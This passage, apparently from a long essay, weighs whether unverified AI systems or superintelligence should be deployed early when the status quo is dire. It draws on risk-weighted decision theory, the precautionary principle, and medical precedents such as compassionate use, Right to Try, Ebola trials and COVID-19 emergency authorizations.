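This caution differs from the risk aversion in the economists' models, which comes from the declining value of extra gains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares two coffee drinkers who both prefer one certain cup to a coin flip between two cups and none. One can't tolerate a second cup, while the other would enjoy it as much as the first but wants to be sure of getting some.

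Extra caution of this kind makes less difference when success would be enormously good. For example, squaring the probability of success in Bostrom's go/no-go model lowers the highest acceptable risk from 97% to 83%.

The main objection is that such weighting is irrational, because people who use it can change their minds for no good reason. Suppose a hospital expects a 90% chance that an epidemic will end by itself, an outcome worth 100, and a 10% chance that it will face the choice above, with a status quo worth 10. If it squares probabilities, planning to deploy the system if the epidemic continues is worth 84.3 and planning to refuse it is worth 82.9, so the hospital plans to deploy. But if the epidemic does continue, deploying is worth −28 and refusing is worth 10, so the hospital refuses, even though it has learned nothing new about the system. Critics say that people with such preferences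 will accept sure losses, pass up sure gains, and sometimes refuse free information.

Buchak replies that the usual theory can't be the only rational one, because there is no single correct way to balance avoiding bad outcomes against making good ones possible. Buchak (2019) adds in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* that people should evaluate whole courses of action rather than individual choices. A hospital that did this could stick to its plan. It might also refuse one gamble at 60% but accept a hundred independent ones, since their average result would almost certainly be close to 20.

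Her theory also allows some common preferences that expected utility theory rules out. Most people prefer $1 million for sure to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The economist Maurice Allais pointed out that these two choices cannot both maximise expected utility, whatever value a person places on each sum.

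These are good reasons to think the weighting is permissible, but the hospital example is still a warning about emergency plans. Officials who approve a gamble while the emergency is unlikely may refuse it when the emergency comes, or be bound to a gamble they no longer want.

Most decisions about AI affect other people, whose attitudes to risk are unknown. Buchak proposes assuming that they are as cautious as a reasonable person could be, unless we know otherwise. For example, a driver needs the passengers' permission to take a carpool out with broken seatbelts, but not to make them late by fixing the seatbelts first. She tentatively suggests that the most cautious reasonable person cares about five times as much about the worse half of outcomes as about the better half. By that standard, the system in the table would need about a 79% chance of success, or 69% in the dire status quo. She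 rejects maximin as unreasonable because it gives no weight to what might go well.

### Precaution when inaction is also dangerous

The precautionary principle says that people should guard against serious harm before anyone has proved that it will happen. A weak version, in the Rio Declaration of 1992, says only that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious environmental damage. A stronger version, in a statement from the 1998 Wingspread conference, puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes a potentially harmful activity. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that maximin should be applied to AI because the technology could be catastrophic and nobody can measure the danger precisely.

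The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends a narrower principle, based on the work of John Rawls. He thinks maximin is the right rule when all of these conditions hold:

- Nobody can estimate the probabilities reliably.
- The decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The options that maximin rules out could have unacceptable results.
- The dangers are realistic.

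Gardiner imagines a choice between an option that brings either $100 or a bullet and one that brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Without any idea of the odds, nearly everyone would choose the second option, giving up the chance of an extra $50 to avoid the bullet.

A healthy young person who is content with an ordinary lifespan might see superintelligence in the same way. The heart patient can't, because refusing surgery guarantees only a few more months and the patient badly wants more. Gardiner's second condition makes sense only if the guaranteed minimum is acceptable, so it generally fails when the status quo is dire.

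Maximin is a poor guide for another reason if inaction could also end in catastrophe. It ignores how likely each catastrophe is. A nuclear war could cause human extinction without superintelligence, and a misaligned superintelligence could cause it too. The worst cases are then equally bad, so maximin ranks the options equally, even if one catastrophe is a thousand times more likely than the other. If one worst case is slightly less bad, maximin favors that option, however likely its worst case is.

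Buchak's weighting handles this better. Suppose the dire status quo is a gamble, with a 50% chance of −100 and a 50% chance of 60. Its average value is still −20, but a cautious person who squares probabilities values it at −60, well below the −28 for deploying. That person would refuse the system if the alternative were a certain −20, but should accept it here. So extreme caution can support an early deployment if waiting carries a high enough chance of catastrophe, but not if waiting is merely unpleasant.

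Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objects that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids every option, including inaction, because each one creates some risk. Under that version, a hospital in an epidemic could neither use an unverified X-ray tool, because it might send sick people home, nor ban it, because patients would be left waiting for a diagnosis.

One reply is that only realistic threats count. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster finds that scholars of the principle agree on this, despite their other disagreements. This prevents paralysis when the only objection to a precaution is far-fetched, but it doesn't help the hospital, which faces realistic dangers on both sides.

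A better reply is to compare how much danger each option carries. In Buchak's climate policy example, limiting emissions lowers the chance of disaster from 5% to 1% but makes everyone poorer if no disaster happens. Both policies carry some danger, but a sufficiently cautious person can still choose between them. The drawback is that precaution becomes a matter of degree, and a large enough benefit can outweigh it. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* (Stefánsson 2018) proves results that illustrate how hard it is to combine strict versions of the principle with any trade-off between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods.

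Sunstein has since accepted maximin in some cases. In his 2024 article, he recommends asking how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and what people would lose by avoiding it. People can often answer both questions roughly without knowing any probabilities. He thinks maximin makes most sense when one option has a far worse worst case, the possible gains are similar, and caution doesn't require too much sacrifice. Where the downsides are similar and one option has a vastly better upside, he would consider the opposite rule, maximax, which selects the option with the best possible outcome. He also warns that a society which spent heavily to remove every catastrophe of unknown probability might have nothing left for serious dangers that are 90% likely.

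These conditions suit a comfortable society considering a launch to speed up economic growth, but not an argument from a dire status quo, which rests on the claim that caution does too much harm. Somebody has to check that claim before choosing the rule, so premise 1 matters even when nobody can estimate the odds in premise 2.

### Checking for attachment to the status quo

People may also prefer the status quo simply because they are used to it. In one survey, researchers offered two groups of Californian electricity customers six combinations of reliability and price. One group had much more reliable service than the other. About 60% of those with reliable service chose to keep it, and only 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service. Among those with unreliable service, 58.3% chose to keep it, and only 5.8% chose the reliable service.

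Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, propose a check for this bias. If someone thinks that increasing something would be bad, we can ask whether decreasing it would be good. If they think both changes would be bad, they should explain why the present amount is about right. Without a good explanation, we have reason to suspect bias. Their main example is human intelligence. Some people think that safely raising it would do more harm than good, but very few would want to lower it.

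The test can be useful for AI. If a regulator believes that requiring either more or less evidence for diagnostic tools would be harmful, it should be able to explain why the present standard is right. It may well have a reason, such as long experience with medical devices. People who want AI development to slow down easily pass the test when they oppose speeding it up, because they favor a change in the opposite direction.

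Bostrom and Ord's reversal test is much weaker for a decision to launch a superintelligence. It works best for small changes to something that people can adjust in both directions, and Bostrom and Ord acknowledge that it gives a less definite answer for very large ones. They also accept that leaving things alone can be sensible if the potential losses are high and the potential gains low. Their example assumes a medically safe way to raise intelligence, whereas the safety of an unverified AI system is unknown. The test also deals only with consequences, so it can't fully answer an objection about consent. Clarke (2016) argues in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement* that the test is useful in fewer situations than Bostrom and Ord believe.

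Bostrom and Ord's second version, the double reversal test, is meant to account for the risks and drawbacks of change. In their example, a poison in the water supply threatens to make everyone less intelligent, and people use a safe gene therapy to cancel out the effect. Years later the poison disappears, so everyone is about to become more intelligent than before. Hardly anyone would want to add new poison to prevent this, which suggests that the therapy would have been a good idea even without the poison.

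Now suppose a hospital loses half its radiologists and uses an unverified AI tool to fill the gap. If the tool works well, switching it off when new radiologists arrive three years later would seem foolish, because the hospital would by then have three years of results. The people in the story, however, knew from the start that their therapy was safe. A hospital with enough radiologists and no results can't assume that it would reach the same conclusion.

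## Compassionate use and consent to unproven treatment

Doctors often face a small version of the argument from a dire status quo. A patient is dying, the approved treatments have failed, and there is a drug that nobody has shown to be safe or effective. Giving the patient that drug outside a clinical trial is called compassionate use, or expanded access in US law. Before 1987, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no formal rules for this and let patients have such drugs informally (FDA, 2009). It has since set rules for when the risk is acceptable.

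### The conditions for expanded access

The FDA's *Expanded Access* gives the first five of these conditions. Consent and outside review are also necessary.

- **Serious illness.** The patient's disease must be serious or immediately life-threatening. The FDA defines the latter as a reasonable likelihood of death within months, or of premature death without early treatment.
- **No alternative.** No comparable or satisfactory therapy exists.
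- **No place in a trial.** The patient can't enrol in a clinical trial.
- **Benefit that justifies the risk.** The FDA must judge that the potential benefit justifies the potential risks. The patient's doctor must also find that the drug's probable risk is no greater than the disease's, as the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory explains in *Let It Grow*.
- **No harm to trials.** Supplying the drug must not interfere with the research that could lead to its approval.
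- **Consent.** The patient, or someone legally entitled to speak for the patient, must agree after learning that the drug is unproven.
- **Review.** The FDA must allow the treatment, and an ethics board must approve it. Columbia University's *Expanded Access of Investigational Products* describes a simpler ethics procedure for single patients and an exception for emergencies that leave no time for prior approval.

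These conditions cover most of the argument's six premises. The doctor's comparison of the two risks provides the floor on loss that premise 3 needs. Under this test, a patient who will probably die within months may take a very dangerous drug, but a patient whose disease is serious but rarely fatal may not. Outside review helps with premise 6 because the reviewers are neither the dying patient nor the drug's seller.

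The conditions about trials protect future patients. If anyone could get a promising drug outside a trial, few people would join one and accept a 50% chance of receiving the standard treatment instead. Researchers might then never find out whether the drug works.

The FDA rarely refuses a compassionate use request. Between fiscal years 2019 and 2023 it allowed 17,806 of 17,964 requests for single patients, or 99%, according to FactCheck.org's *No Evidence for Trump's Right to Try Claim* (2026). Over half of those requests came in fiscal 2020, the year Covid-19 arrived. In 2023, the latest year in the FDA's *Expanded Access (Compassionate Use) Submission Data*, the agency allowed 2,362 of 2,398 requests for drugs and biological products, including requests for groups as well as individuals. It also approved 823 of 845 requests for medical devices. Some medical software counts as a device,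 so a hospital could in principle request compassionate use of an unapproved AI tool for a single patient.

The FDA's 99% approval rate covers only requests for drugs that the manufacturer has already agreed to provide, so it overstates how many of the patients who want an experimental drug get it. Peter Lurie, a former FDA official, told FactCheck.org that companies are far more likely to refuse than the agency is. The FDA's review is still useful because the agency may know of results that a dying patient's own doctor doesn't. The bioethicist Alison Bateman-House pointed out that the FDA has confidential results from other patients and can require a safer treatment plan before it approves a request.

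### The Right to Try Act

The Right to Try Act of 2018 lets patients take an unapproved drug without permission from the FDA or an ethics board. The FDA's *Right to Try* lists the remaining conditions. The patient must have a life-threatening disease, have exhausted the approved treatments, be unable to join a trial of the drug, and give written consent. The drug must still be in active development and have completed a phase 1 trial, which usually involves 20 to 80 people and mainly checks whether a drug is safe enough for further testing. As with expanded access, the company can refuse to supply the drug.

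Few companies have used the Right to Try Act. The FDA's *Right to Try Annual Reporting Summary* counts 12 drugs through 2022, four in 2023 and five in 2024. Companies have to report how many patients they treated, but the FDA doesn't publish the number. President Trump has repeatedly said the act saved thousands of lives, but FactCheck.org found no evidence for this. In a survey of 238 community cancer doctors, 46% had tried to use expanded access and 14% had tried to use Right to Try. The act removed the need for FDA permission, which was already a small obstacle, and companies hoping for FDA approval have little reason to avoid the agency.

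Others also learn very little from patients treated under the act. The Congressional Research Service's *Expanded Access and Right to Try* notes that the act limits how the FDA can use these patients' results. That limit may reassure a company that fears one death will ruin its application. But the FDA's yearly figures show that it did not use patient outcomes in reviewing any of the 21 drugs.

Some politicians want to extend the right to people who are less desperate. A bill that Congressman Andy Biggs introduced in June 2026 would cover individualised treatments for diseases that are severely debilitating but not necessarily fatal (Rossmann, *Biggs Introduces Right to Try Bill*, 2026). Montana has gone further and, since July 2026, has allowed companies to offer experimental treatments to people with no terminal diagnosis, according to MATR's *First experimental drug approved under Montana's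 new, controversial right-to-try law* (2026). Niklas Anzinger, one of the first entrepreneurs to take an interest, specialises in anti-ageing. A healthy 50-year-old can consent to an unproven treatment for ageing as freely as a dying patient can, but has decades of life to lose.

### Abigail Alliance v. von Eschenbach

Before Congress acted, patients had tried to win a similar right in court. The Abigail Alliance, a group of terminally ill patients and their supporters, wanted companies to be allowed to sell drugs to such patients after phase 1. It argued that people with no other options face a "different risk-benefit tradeoff", and that the average of seven years a drug spent in testing amounted to a death sentence for them. A three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for the Alliance in 2006 by two votes to one. The full court reversed that decision by eight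 votes to two in *Abigail Alliance for Better Access to Developmental Drugs v. von Eschenbach* (2007).

The judges had to decide whether the Constitution guarantees this right, not whether early access is a good idea. Under the Supreme Court's test, a right that the Constitution doesn't mention must be deeply rooted in the country's history. The Alliance pointed out that federal law didn't require proof of a drug's effectiveness until 1962. Judge Thomas Griffith, writing for the majority, replied that American governments had regulated dangerous drugs since a Virginia act of 1736, and that the drugs in question were unproven for safety as well as effectiveness. He added that a past lack of regulation doesn't create a right to be free of it.

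The Alliance also relied on older legal principles that protect people who act to save a life, including the defence of necessity. Griffith answered that this defence was unavailable because Congress had already weighed the values at stake. He also argued that nobody can know an experimental drug is necessary until the trials are over, since most such drugs turn out to provide no benefit. Only about 5% of the cancer drugs that enter clinical trials win approval.

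Judge Judith Rogers dissented because she thought the majority had described the right too narrowly. She thought the case concerned the right to try to save one's own life, which the majority had left "out in the cold" (California Healthline, *Court Denies Terminally Ill Patients Access to Experimental Drugs*). She accused the majority of confusing what is necessary with what is sufficient. An unproven drug may be a patient's only chance even if it probably won't work.

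Rogers is right that a small chance can justify a gamble, but the threshold formula shows why the majority's worry about safety matters too. Suppose a patient has six months to live, and a drug would extend this to five years if it worked. If failure would shorten the patient's life by one month, the drug needs just under a 2% chance of success to justify the gamble. If failure would shorten it by three months, the drug needs about a 5% chance, which is roughly the share of cancer drugs that win approval. So even for this patient, the right choice depends on how toxic the drug is, which a phase 1 trial measures only roughly.

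Later trials have often uncovered dangers that phase 1 missed. The court cited milrinone, a heart drug that raised deaths by 28%, and torcetrapib, which Pfizer abandoned during a trial of more than 15,000 people because those taking it were dying at a higher rate than those on placebo. These patients were generally not terminally ill, so the examples are better evidence of how little phase 1 proves than of what a dying patient should accept.

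### A cancer treatment that spread before its trials

Thousands of patients can take the same reasonable-looking risk on an unproven treatment without any of them benefiting. In the late 1980s, doctors began treating breast cancer with chemotherapy several times stronger than usual. Such doses destroy the bone marrow, so doctors removed some of the patient's marrow or blood stem cells beforehand and returned them afterwards. Early studies reported that tumours shrank more often than with ordinary chemotherapy, and many women whose cancer had spread wanted the treatment.

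When women with breast cancer sought high-dose chemotherapy with a bone marrow transplant, insurers called it experimental and often refused to pay. In 1993, a California jury ordered one insurer to pay $89 million for refusing to cover it for Nelene Fox, who had since died. Many insurers then began covering the treatment, and some states required them to. In *False Hope* (2007), Richard Rettig and colleagues estimate that more than 30,000 women had it before trials showed that it didn't work. Because women could get it without joining a trial, those trials struggled to recruit and took most of the 1990s.

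Edward Stadtmauer in Philadelphia led one of these trials, published in 2000. The researchers gave ordinary chemotherapy to 553 women with metastatic breast cancer, then randomly assigned 199 of the responders to either a transplant with high-dose chemotherapy or continued ordinary chemotherapy. After three years, 32% of the transplant group and 38% of the others were alive, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The only trials to report a large benefit came from Werner Bezwoda in South Africa, who admitted to misconduct in 2000.

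The treatment also spread to women whose cancer had not yet reached other organs but was likely to return. A later analysis of 15 trials involving 6,210 such women found that it delayed relapse but didn't significantly improve survival. In an earlier review of 13 of these trials, treatment killed 65 women in the high-dose groups and four in the others. Ordinary treatment would have cured some of the women killed by the high-dose treatment, so they had far more to lose than patients with metastatic disease.

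The early results had misled doctors because only fairly young and healthy women could have a transplant, so the comparison was between different kinds of patients. Researchers at the MD Anderson Cancer Center looked back at 1,581 women who had received ordinary chemotherapy and found that those fit enough for a transplant lived for a median of 30 months, compared with 17 months for the rest. A useless treatment given only to the fitter group would have appeared to extend survival considerably. A hospital that tries an AI tool on its easiest cases first could make the same mistake.

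### Ebola and the duty to collect data

In August 2014, two American aid workers with Ebola received ZMapp, a mixture of three antibodies that nobody had tested in humans. Both recovered. Seven patients received the drug before supplies ran out, and five survived. Ebola was killing more than half of patients in West Africa, but several of the seven had intensive care in American or European hospitals, so nobody could tell how much the drug had helped.

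The World Health Organization (WHO) convened an ethics panel that month. It agreed unanimously that offering unproven treatments was ethical in that outbreak, provided patients gave informed consent and were free to refuse, and communities were involved. The panel also said doctors had a moral obligation to collect and share all the data from such use, including compassionate use, and researchers had a duty to test the treatments in the best possible trials. WHO later developed this into rules for monitored emergency use. Under these rules, emergency use is a temporary measure for when a trial can't start immediately, and it must not interfere with one.

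A first trial of ZMapp began in 2015. Eight of the 36 patients who received it died, compared with 13 of 35 who received only standard care. The result was encouraging, but the epidemic ended before the researchers could enrol enough people to be sure the drug worked.

When Ebola broke out in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018, doctors there initially gave patients ZMapp and several newer drugs under the emergency rules. In November they began a randomised trial called PALM. Every patient received good supportive care and one of four drugs:

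| Drug | Patients | Died within 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| ZMapp | 169 | 50% |
| Remdesivir | 175 | 53% |
| MAb114 | 174 | 35% |
| REGN-EB3 | 155 | 34% |

The PALM trial's safety board stopped it early, in August 2019, because the two newer antibody treatments, MAb114 and REGN-EB3, were clearly saving more lives. Every patient in the trial received a drug, so the results don't show that ZMapp was useless, and the 2015 results suggest that ZMapp may have helped. But if doctors had settled on ZMapp because of its reputation, about 15 more of every 100 patients would have died than with the newer drugs.

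The Congolese trial also enrolled 681 people in nine months, during an epidemic in a war zone. Anyone who argues that an emergency leaves no time for a trial has to explain why a trial would be harder to run in their emergency than in that one.

### What makes the patient's gamble acceptable

Compassionate use is easiest to defend when failure can't leave the patient much worse off, when the person who consents bears nearly all the risk, and when few people are involved. AI deployments meet these conditions to very different degrees:

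| Deployment | Is there a floor on loss? | Who bears the risk? | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chooses a last-resort drug for a dying patient | Usually | The patient, who can consent | One person |
| X-ray software runs on every patient | Only if doctors recheck its results | Patients, who may not know about it | Thousands |
| Driverless cars operate in one city | No, since most journeys are already safe | Passengers, but also pedestrians | Small at first |
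| A developer launches a superintelligence | No, for most people | Everyone | The whole world |

Under the expanded access rules, a drug's probable risk must be no greater than the disease's. Whether launching a superintelligence would pass that test depends on the period we consider. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has less than a 1% chance of dying in the next ten years, so a launch with a 20% risk of killing everyone would fail. Over a whole lifetime, the 20-year-old's chance of dying is 100%, so almost any launch would pass. Bostrom uses the longer period when he compares launching superintelligence to heart surgery.

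Scale matters because it determines how much harm happens before anybody notices. If a drug kills the first patient, the doctor can withhold it from the second, but identical software in 500 hospitals can make the same mistake in all of them on the same day. Scale was also a problem with the breast cancer transplants. Each woman consented, and the risk could have been reasonable for each of them individually, but fewer than 30,000 patients would have been enough to show that it was a bad one.

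Many emergency patients can't give consent, for instance because they are unconscious. Since 1996, US rules have allowed some emergency research on such patients if their condition is life-threatening and existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory. The researchers must consult the community beforehand and publish their plans and results. A hospital could do the same before running an unverified AI tool on everyone who arrives. This would give people a chance to object, though it wouldn't amount to consent.

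### Asking everyone

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi carrying you and two close relatives towards a bridge that has begun to lift. The driver asks whether to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. You would refuse. Häggström compares this with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, deciding in 2025 whether to release GPT-5. Eight billion lives were at stake instead of four, nobody could reliably estimate the chance of disaster, and Altman, unlike the driver, had asked almost none of the people at risk. Häggström concludes that Altman had an even stronger duty than the driver to hold back.

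The example is persuasive partly because saving five minutes matters so little. Häggström acknowledges that GPT-5 could do much more good than that, but still thinks the possible harm is far greater. Supporters of an early launch would say that he has left out the dire status quo. Suppose one passenger is having a heart attack, and reaching the hospital five minutes sooner would raise her chance of survival from 50% to 60%. Jumping would then lead to fewer deaths on average, about 0.44 compared with 0.5 for waiting for the bridge. But it would also expose three healthy people to a 1% risk of death that they didn't face before. The driver should ask them first, even though they might well agree.

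Häggström also warns against accepting any fixed risk again with each new model. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would tolerate a 2% chance of AI causing human extinction, because AI might save humanity from other dangers. If every new model carried its own 2% risk, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases. AI companies release new models every few months, whereas a patient usually tries a last-resort treatment only once.

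Medical consent is hard to extend to the whole world. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson objects that if everybody has a veto, one person can stop any project that affects many people, which would have prevented most technological progress. He argues that anything less than a universal veto isn't informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out". Häggström accepts this and asks instead for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In his 2026 reply to Bostrom, Häggström says requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a prohibition, which even he finds excessive. He asks for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population.

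Häggström also criticises Bostrom's analysis for leaving out consent. He expects that most ordinary people would find it absurd to be asked what risk of extinction they would accept for a chance of living to 1,000. Overruling them for their own good would be paternalism, which he rejects when it could mean a 95% risk of killing everyone. Bostrom says his analysis doesn't by itself imply any particular policy, since nobody fully controls the timing and attempts to change it can backfire. That leaves room for a consent requirement, but his paper doesn't discuss one.

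### Inaction without consent

Nobody consented to the status quo either, and some of the people who die every day would gladly have accepted a risky launch. It seems odd to require a person's permission to expose them to a new danger but not to withhold something that might save them. The Abigail Alliance made the same complaint on behalf of dying patients.

One answer is that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. Most legal systems treat the two differently, and doctors may not kill one patient to save two others. But someone who thinks the status quo is intolerable is unlikely to find this convincing, especially if far more deaths would be prevented than caused.

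Waiting keeps more choices open than launching does. If people wait and later regret it, those still alive can vote to launch, but nobody can vote again after a launch that kills everyone. Waiting is just as final for those who die in the meantime, though, so this is a reason to hold the vote soon and repeat it rather than put it off.

The objection is much stronger against a universal veto than against a majority vote. A veto would let one contented person keep millions of sick people in the status quo. A vote lets both sides make their case, although whichever side wins, a minority is still exposed to a danger it voted against. A developer that launches without asking anybody can't use the objection to defend itself, because if it's wrong to impose the status quo without consent, it's wrong to impose a launch that way too.

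### Who would accept more risk

A vote on when to launch would divide people because they have different amounts to lose. Bostrom explains that the old and the sick have reason to prefer an earlier launch because they are less likely to live long enough to benefit from a later, safer one, while the poor have less to lose and more to gain from abundance.

In Bostrom's go/no-go model, these differences hardly matter, since even someone with 60 years left could accept a 96% risk. The groups disagree mainly about how long to wait. If safety research cuts the launch risk by 10% a year, his timing formula gives these results for people with different life expectancies:

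| Years left without superintelligence | Launch when risk reaches | Wait if risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | None |
| 5 | 65% | None |
| 20 | 32% | 4.3 years |
| 40 | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 60 | 13% | 12.7 years |

These figures are based on a constant yearly risk of death for each person, so they understate how long young people should wait. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the low death rate that Bostrom expects after a successful launch. If only length of life counts, that person gains nothing from launching until their risk of death starts to rise with age. The best wait is then about 30 years rather than 12.7, although it would be shorter if superintelligence also made life much better.

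So no single launch date is right for everyone. If launching today carries a 50% risk, a patient with a year to live should want to launch immediately, while the 20-year-old should want to wait until middle age. In medicine, each could choose separately because one patient's experimental drug doesn't endanger another, but an AI launch forces the same gamble on both.

Many people think that policy should give extra weight to the worst off, and Bostrom suggests that this may be a reason to launch superintelligence sooner, because the worst off would generally benefit. He considers but rejects the opposite view, that a person who has reached 70 has already had a full life and the young deserve more protection. He argues that old age seems less worth extending mainly when it brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure.

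Extra weight for the worst off seems reasonable when it means giving them more of some benefit, but it is harder to defend when it means accepting a higher risk of killing other people. Appealing to the interests of the poor also assumes that they would share in the gains, though a company or government that launches a superintelligence may not have promised them anything.

A worldwide vote would probably favour waiting if people voted purely in their own interest. Only about a tenth of the world's population is over 65, so the people with the most to lose from delay would be easily outvoted. Children, who have the most to lose from a failed launch, couldn't vote. A real vote would be less predictable, since grandparents care about their grandchildren and many people would vote on religious or moral grounds.

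Sick and elderly people's wishes are also easy to misjudge. Bostrom cites a study in which researchers asked hospital patients aged 80 and over how much of a remaining year of life they would give up to spend the rest of it in excellent health. More than two-thirds would give up a month at most. The people who would have made decisions for them if they became too ill expected them to give up more. Trading time for health isn't the same as gambling with one's life, but the result suggests that many old and sick people may value their remaining time too much to risk it on an early launch. A developer who wants to launch early on their behalf could ask them.

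## Emergency authorization in the COVID-19 pandemic

Compassionate use usually concerns one patient at a time, but in an epidemic a government may want to offer an unproven product to millions. The United States can do this with an emergency use authorization (EUA). FDLI's *FDA Emergency Use Authorization* traces the power to a 2004 law that Congress passed after the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters, mainly with bioterrorism in mind. The FDA used it sparingly until 2020, when COVID-19 led it to authorize hundreds of tests, devices, drugs and vaccines. Large trials later showed which of the drugs and vaccines had been worth authorizing.

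### How an EUA works

An EUA takes two decisions. The Secretary of Health and Human Services (HHS) first declares that circumstances justify emergency use. The declaration needs a finding by the Secretary of Homeland Security, Defense or HHS that there is an emergency or a serious threat of one. The FDA can then authorize individual products, and the FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization of Medical Products and Related Authorities* (2017) gives four tests that each must pass:

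- **A serious threat.** The agent behind the emergency can cause a serious or life-threatening disease.
- **Some evidence of effectiveness.** It is reasonable to believe that the product "may be effective". This is a lower standard than the one for ordinary approval.
- **Benefits that outweigh risks.** The FDA compares known and potential benefits with known and potential risks.
- **No alternative.** There is no adequate, approved and available substitute. An approved product that is in short supply counts as unavailable.

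These tests correspond to premises 1 to 3 of the argument from a dire status quo, and none corresponds to premise 4. The FDA has to consider any results from good clinical trials, but it doesn't have to find that the harm of waiting for a trial would outweigh the trial's benefits. Its guidance does encourage companies to run trials alongside an EUA or instead of one.

Under an EUA, patients must be told, as far as the emergency allows, that the product has only emergency authorization, what its known risks are, how much remains unknown, and that they can refuse it. This is less than the informed consent that research normally requires. Manufacturers of unapproved products must keep records, and somebody must monitor and report serious harm. The FDA can also restrict who gives the product, who receives it and how the company advertises it.

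The FDA can revoke an EUA if the product no longer meets the criteria for authorization, or to protect public health. Patients who have already started treatment may continue if their doctor thinks it necessary.

### Three products under one standard

The FDA applied the same four tests to products with very different evidence behind them:

| Product | First EUA | Best evidence at the time | What later evidence showed |
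|---|---|---|---|
| Hydroxychloroquine | March 2020 | Laboratory studies and small, poorly controlled reports | No benefit in hospital, and probably slightly more deaths |
| Convalescent plasma | August 2020 | Tens of thousands of treated patients, with no untreated group | No benefit for most hospital patients |
| Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine | December 2020 | A randomised trial of more than 43,000 people | Strong protection against severe disease |

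On March 28, the FDA gave emergency authorization to hydroxychloroquine, an old drug for malaria and lupus, and its close relative chloroquine. It later listed the evidence it had at the time (FDA, 2020). Both drugs appeared to stop the virus in laboratory dishes, and their side effects were familiar. A brief report on 100 patients in China described improvement compared with an unspecified control group, and a French study of 20 patients found that they cleared the virus faster than a control group that wasn't randomly assigned. The authorization covered only hospital patients who couldn't join a trial.

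President Trump had publicly endorsed the drugs days before the decision, according to FDLI. Rick Bright, who led the federal agency that requested the EUA, called it a compromise to "rein in" the administration's promotion of hydroxychloroquine, BioPharma Dive reported. Doctors were already prescribing the drug widely, so refusing an EUA wouldn't have stopped them.

Patrizia Cavazzoni, who ran the FDA's drug centre, defended the hydroxychloroquine EUA at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *The Food and Drug Administration's Emergency Use Authorization* (2021). She said that patients were dying, with no standard treatment and no other treatment expected soon. She added that the EUA was narrow and that the FDA revoked it when new data arrived. All of this is true, but the desperate state of the hospitals was not evidence of whether hydroxychloroquine worked.

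The main evidence on hydroxychloroquine came from RECOVERY, a British trial of several COVID-19 treatments. It randomly assigned 1,561 hospital patients to hydroxychloroquine and 3,155 to usual care alone (Horby, Mafham and colleagues, 2020). Within 28 days, 27.0% of the hydroxychloroquine group had died, compared with 25.0% of the usual-care group. That difference could easily be due to chance. But patients on the drug stayed in hospital longer, and those not already on a ventilator were more likely to need one or die.

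The FDA revoked the EUA on June 15, after 79 days. *Mortality outcomes with hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine in COVID-19* (Axfors, Schmitt and colleagues, 2021) combined 26 trials of hydroxychloroquine and found that the drug raised the odds of death by 11%, with a plausible range of 2% to 20%. For patients with a 25% risk of death, that means about two extra deaths per 100. Two large trials that used fairly high doses, RECOVERY and one other, largely determine this result, so a lower dose may have done less harm.

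Millions of people had taken hydroxychloroquine safely, but most of them had malaria or lupus rather than failing lungs. Their experience was therefore weaker evidence than it seemed that the drug would do only limited harm to COVID-19 patients.

Some of the doubts could have been raised without a trial. When FDA scientists rechecked the laboratory studies, they calculated that the authorized doses would leave far too little of the drug available in the lungs to stop the virus. A dose high enough to do so would have been too toxic. Part of this reassessment used studies the agency already had in March. A few more days of checking might have prevented the mistake, even in an emergency with no time for a trial.

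### A misstated benefit for plasma

Convalescent plasma is the liquid part of blood from people who have recovered from a disease, and it contains their antibodies. Doctors first used it more than a century ago. By August 2020, more than 70,000 Americans had received it for COVID-19 through an expanded access programme led by the Mayo Clinic.

The FDA authorized plasma on August 23, the day before the Republican National Convention began. At the announcement, FDA commissioner Stephen Hahn said that of 100 people sick with COVID-19, plasma would have saved 35. Hahn was misstating a result from a Mayo analysis of about 3,000 patients. In that analysis, 8.9% of those who received plasma rich in antibodies died within a week, compared with 13.7% of those whose plasma had few. The first rate is 35% lower than the second, but the difference is about five deaths per 100 patients. Hahn accepted the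 criticism the next day and said he should have described the reduction as relative.

Even the figure of five in 100 was unproven. Everyone in the analysis had received plasma, so the comparison couldn't show whether plasma was better than none. The patients who got the richer plasma might also have differed in other ways, since nobody had assigned it at random.

The RECOVERY trial added convalescent plasma to its treatments in May 2020 and eventually compared it with usual care in 11,558 patients. In both groups, 24% died within 28 days. The American plasma programme had treated six times as many people by August, but it had no comparison group, so it could not show whether plasma reduced deaths.

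Plasma helped some patients. In a later American trial of 1,181 outpatients, 2.9% of those given antibody-rich plasma soon after falling ill were later hospitalized, compared with 6.3% of those given ordinary plasma. By focusing on hospital patients in desperation, doctors may have given the treatment to people who were already too ill to benefit. The FDA narrowed the EUA in 2021, eventually limiting it to patients with weakened immune systems.

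### Why the vaccines had to meet a higher standard

The formal standard for emergency authorization required no more evidence for vaccines than for hydroxychloroquine. But according to the National Academies, the FDA demanded that vaccines show what its vaccine director, Peter Marks, called "clear and compelling efficacy" in large phase 3 trials, normally the last stage of testing before approval. The agency also wanted about two months of safety follow-up.

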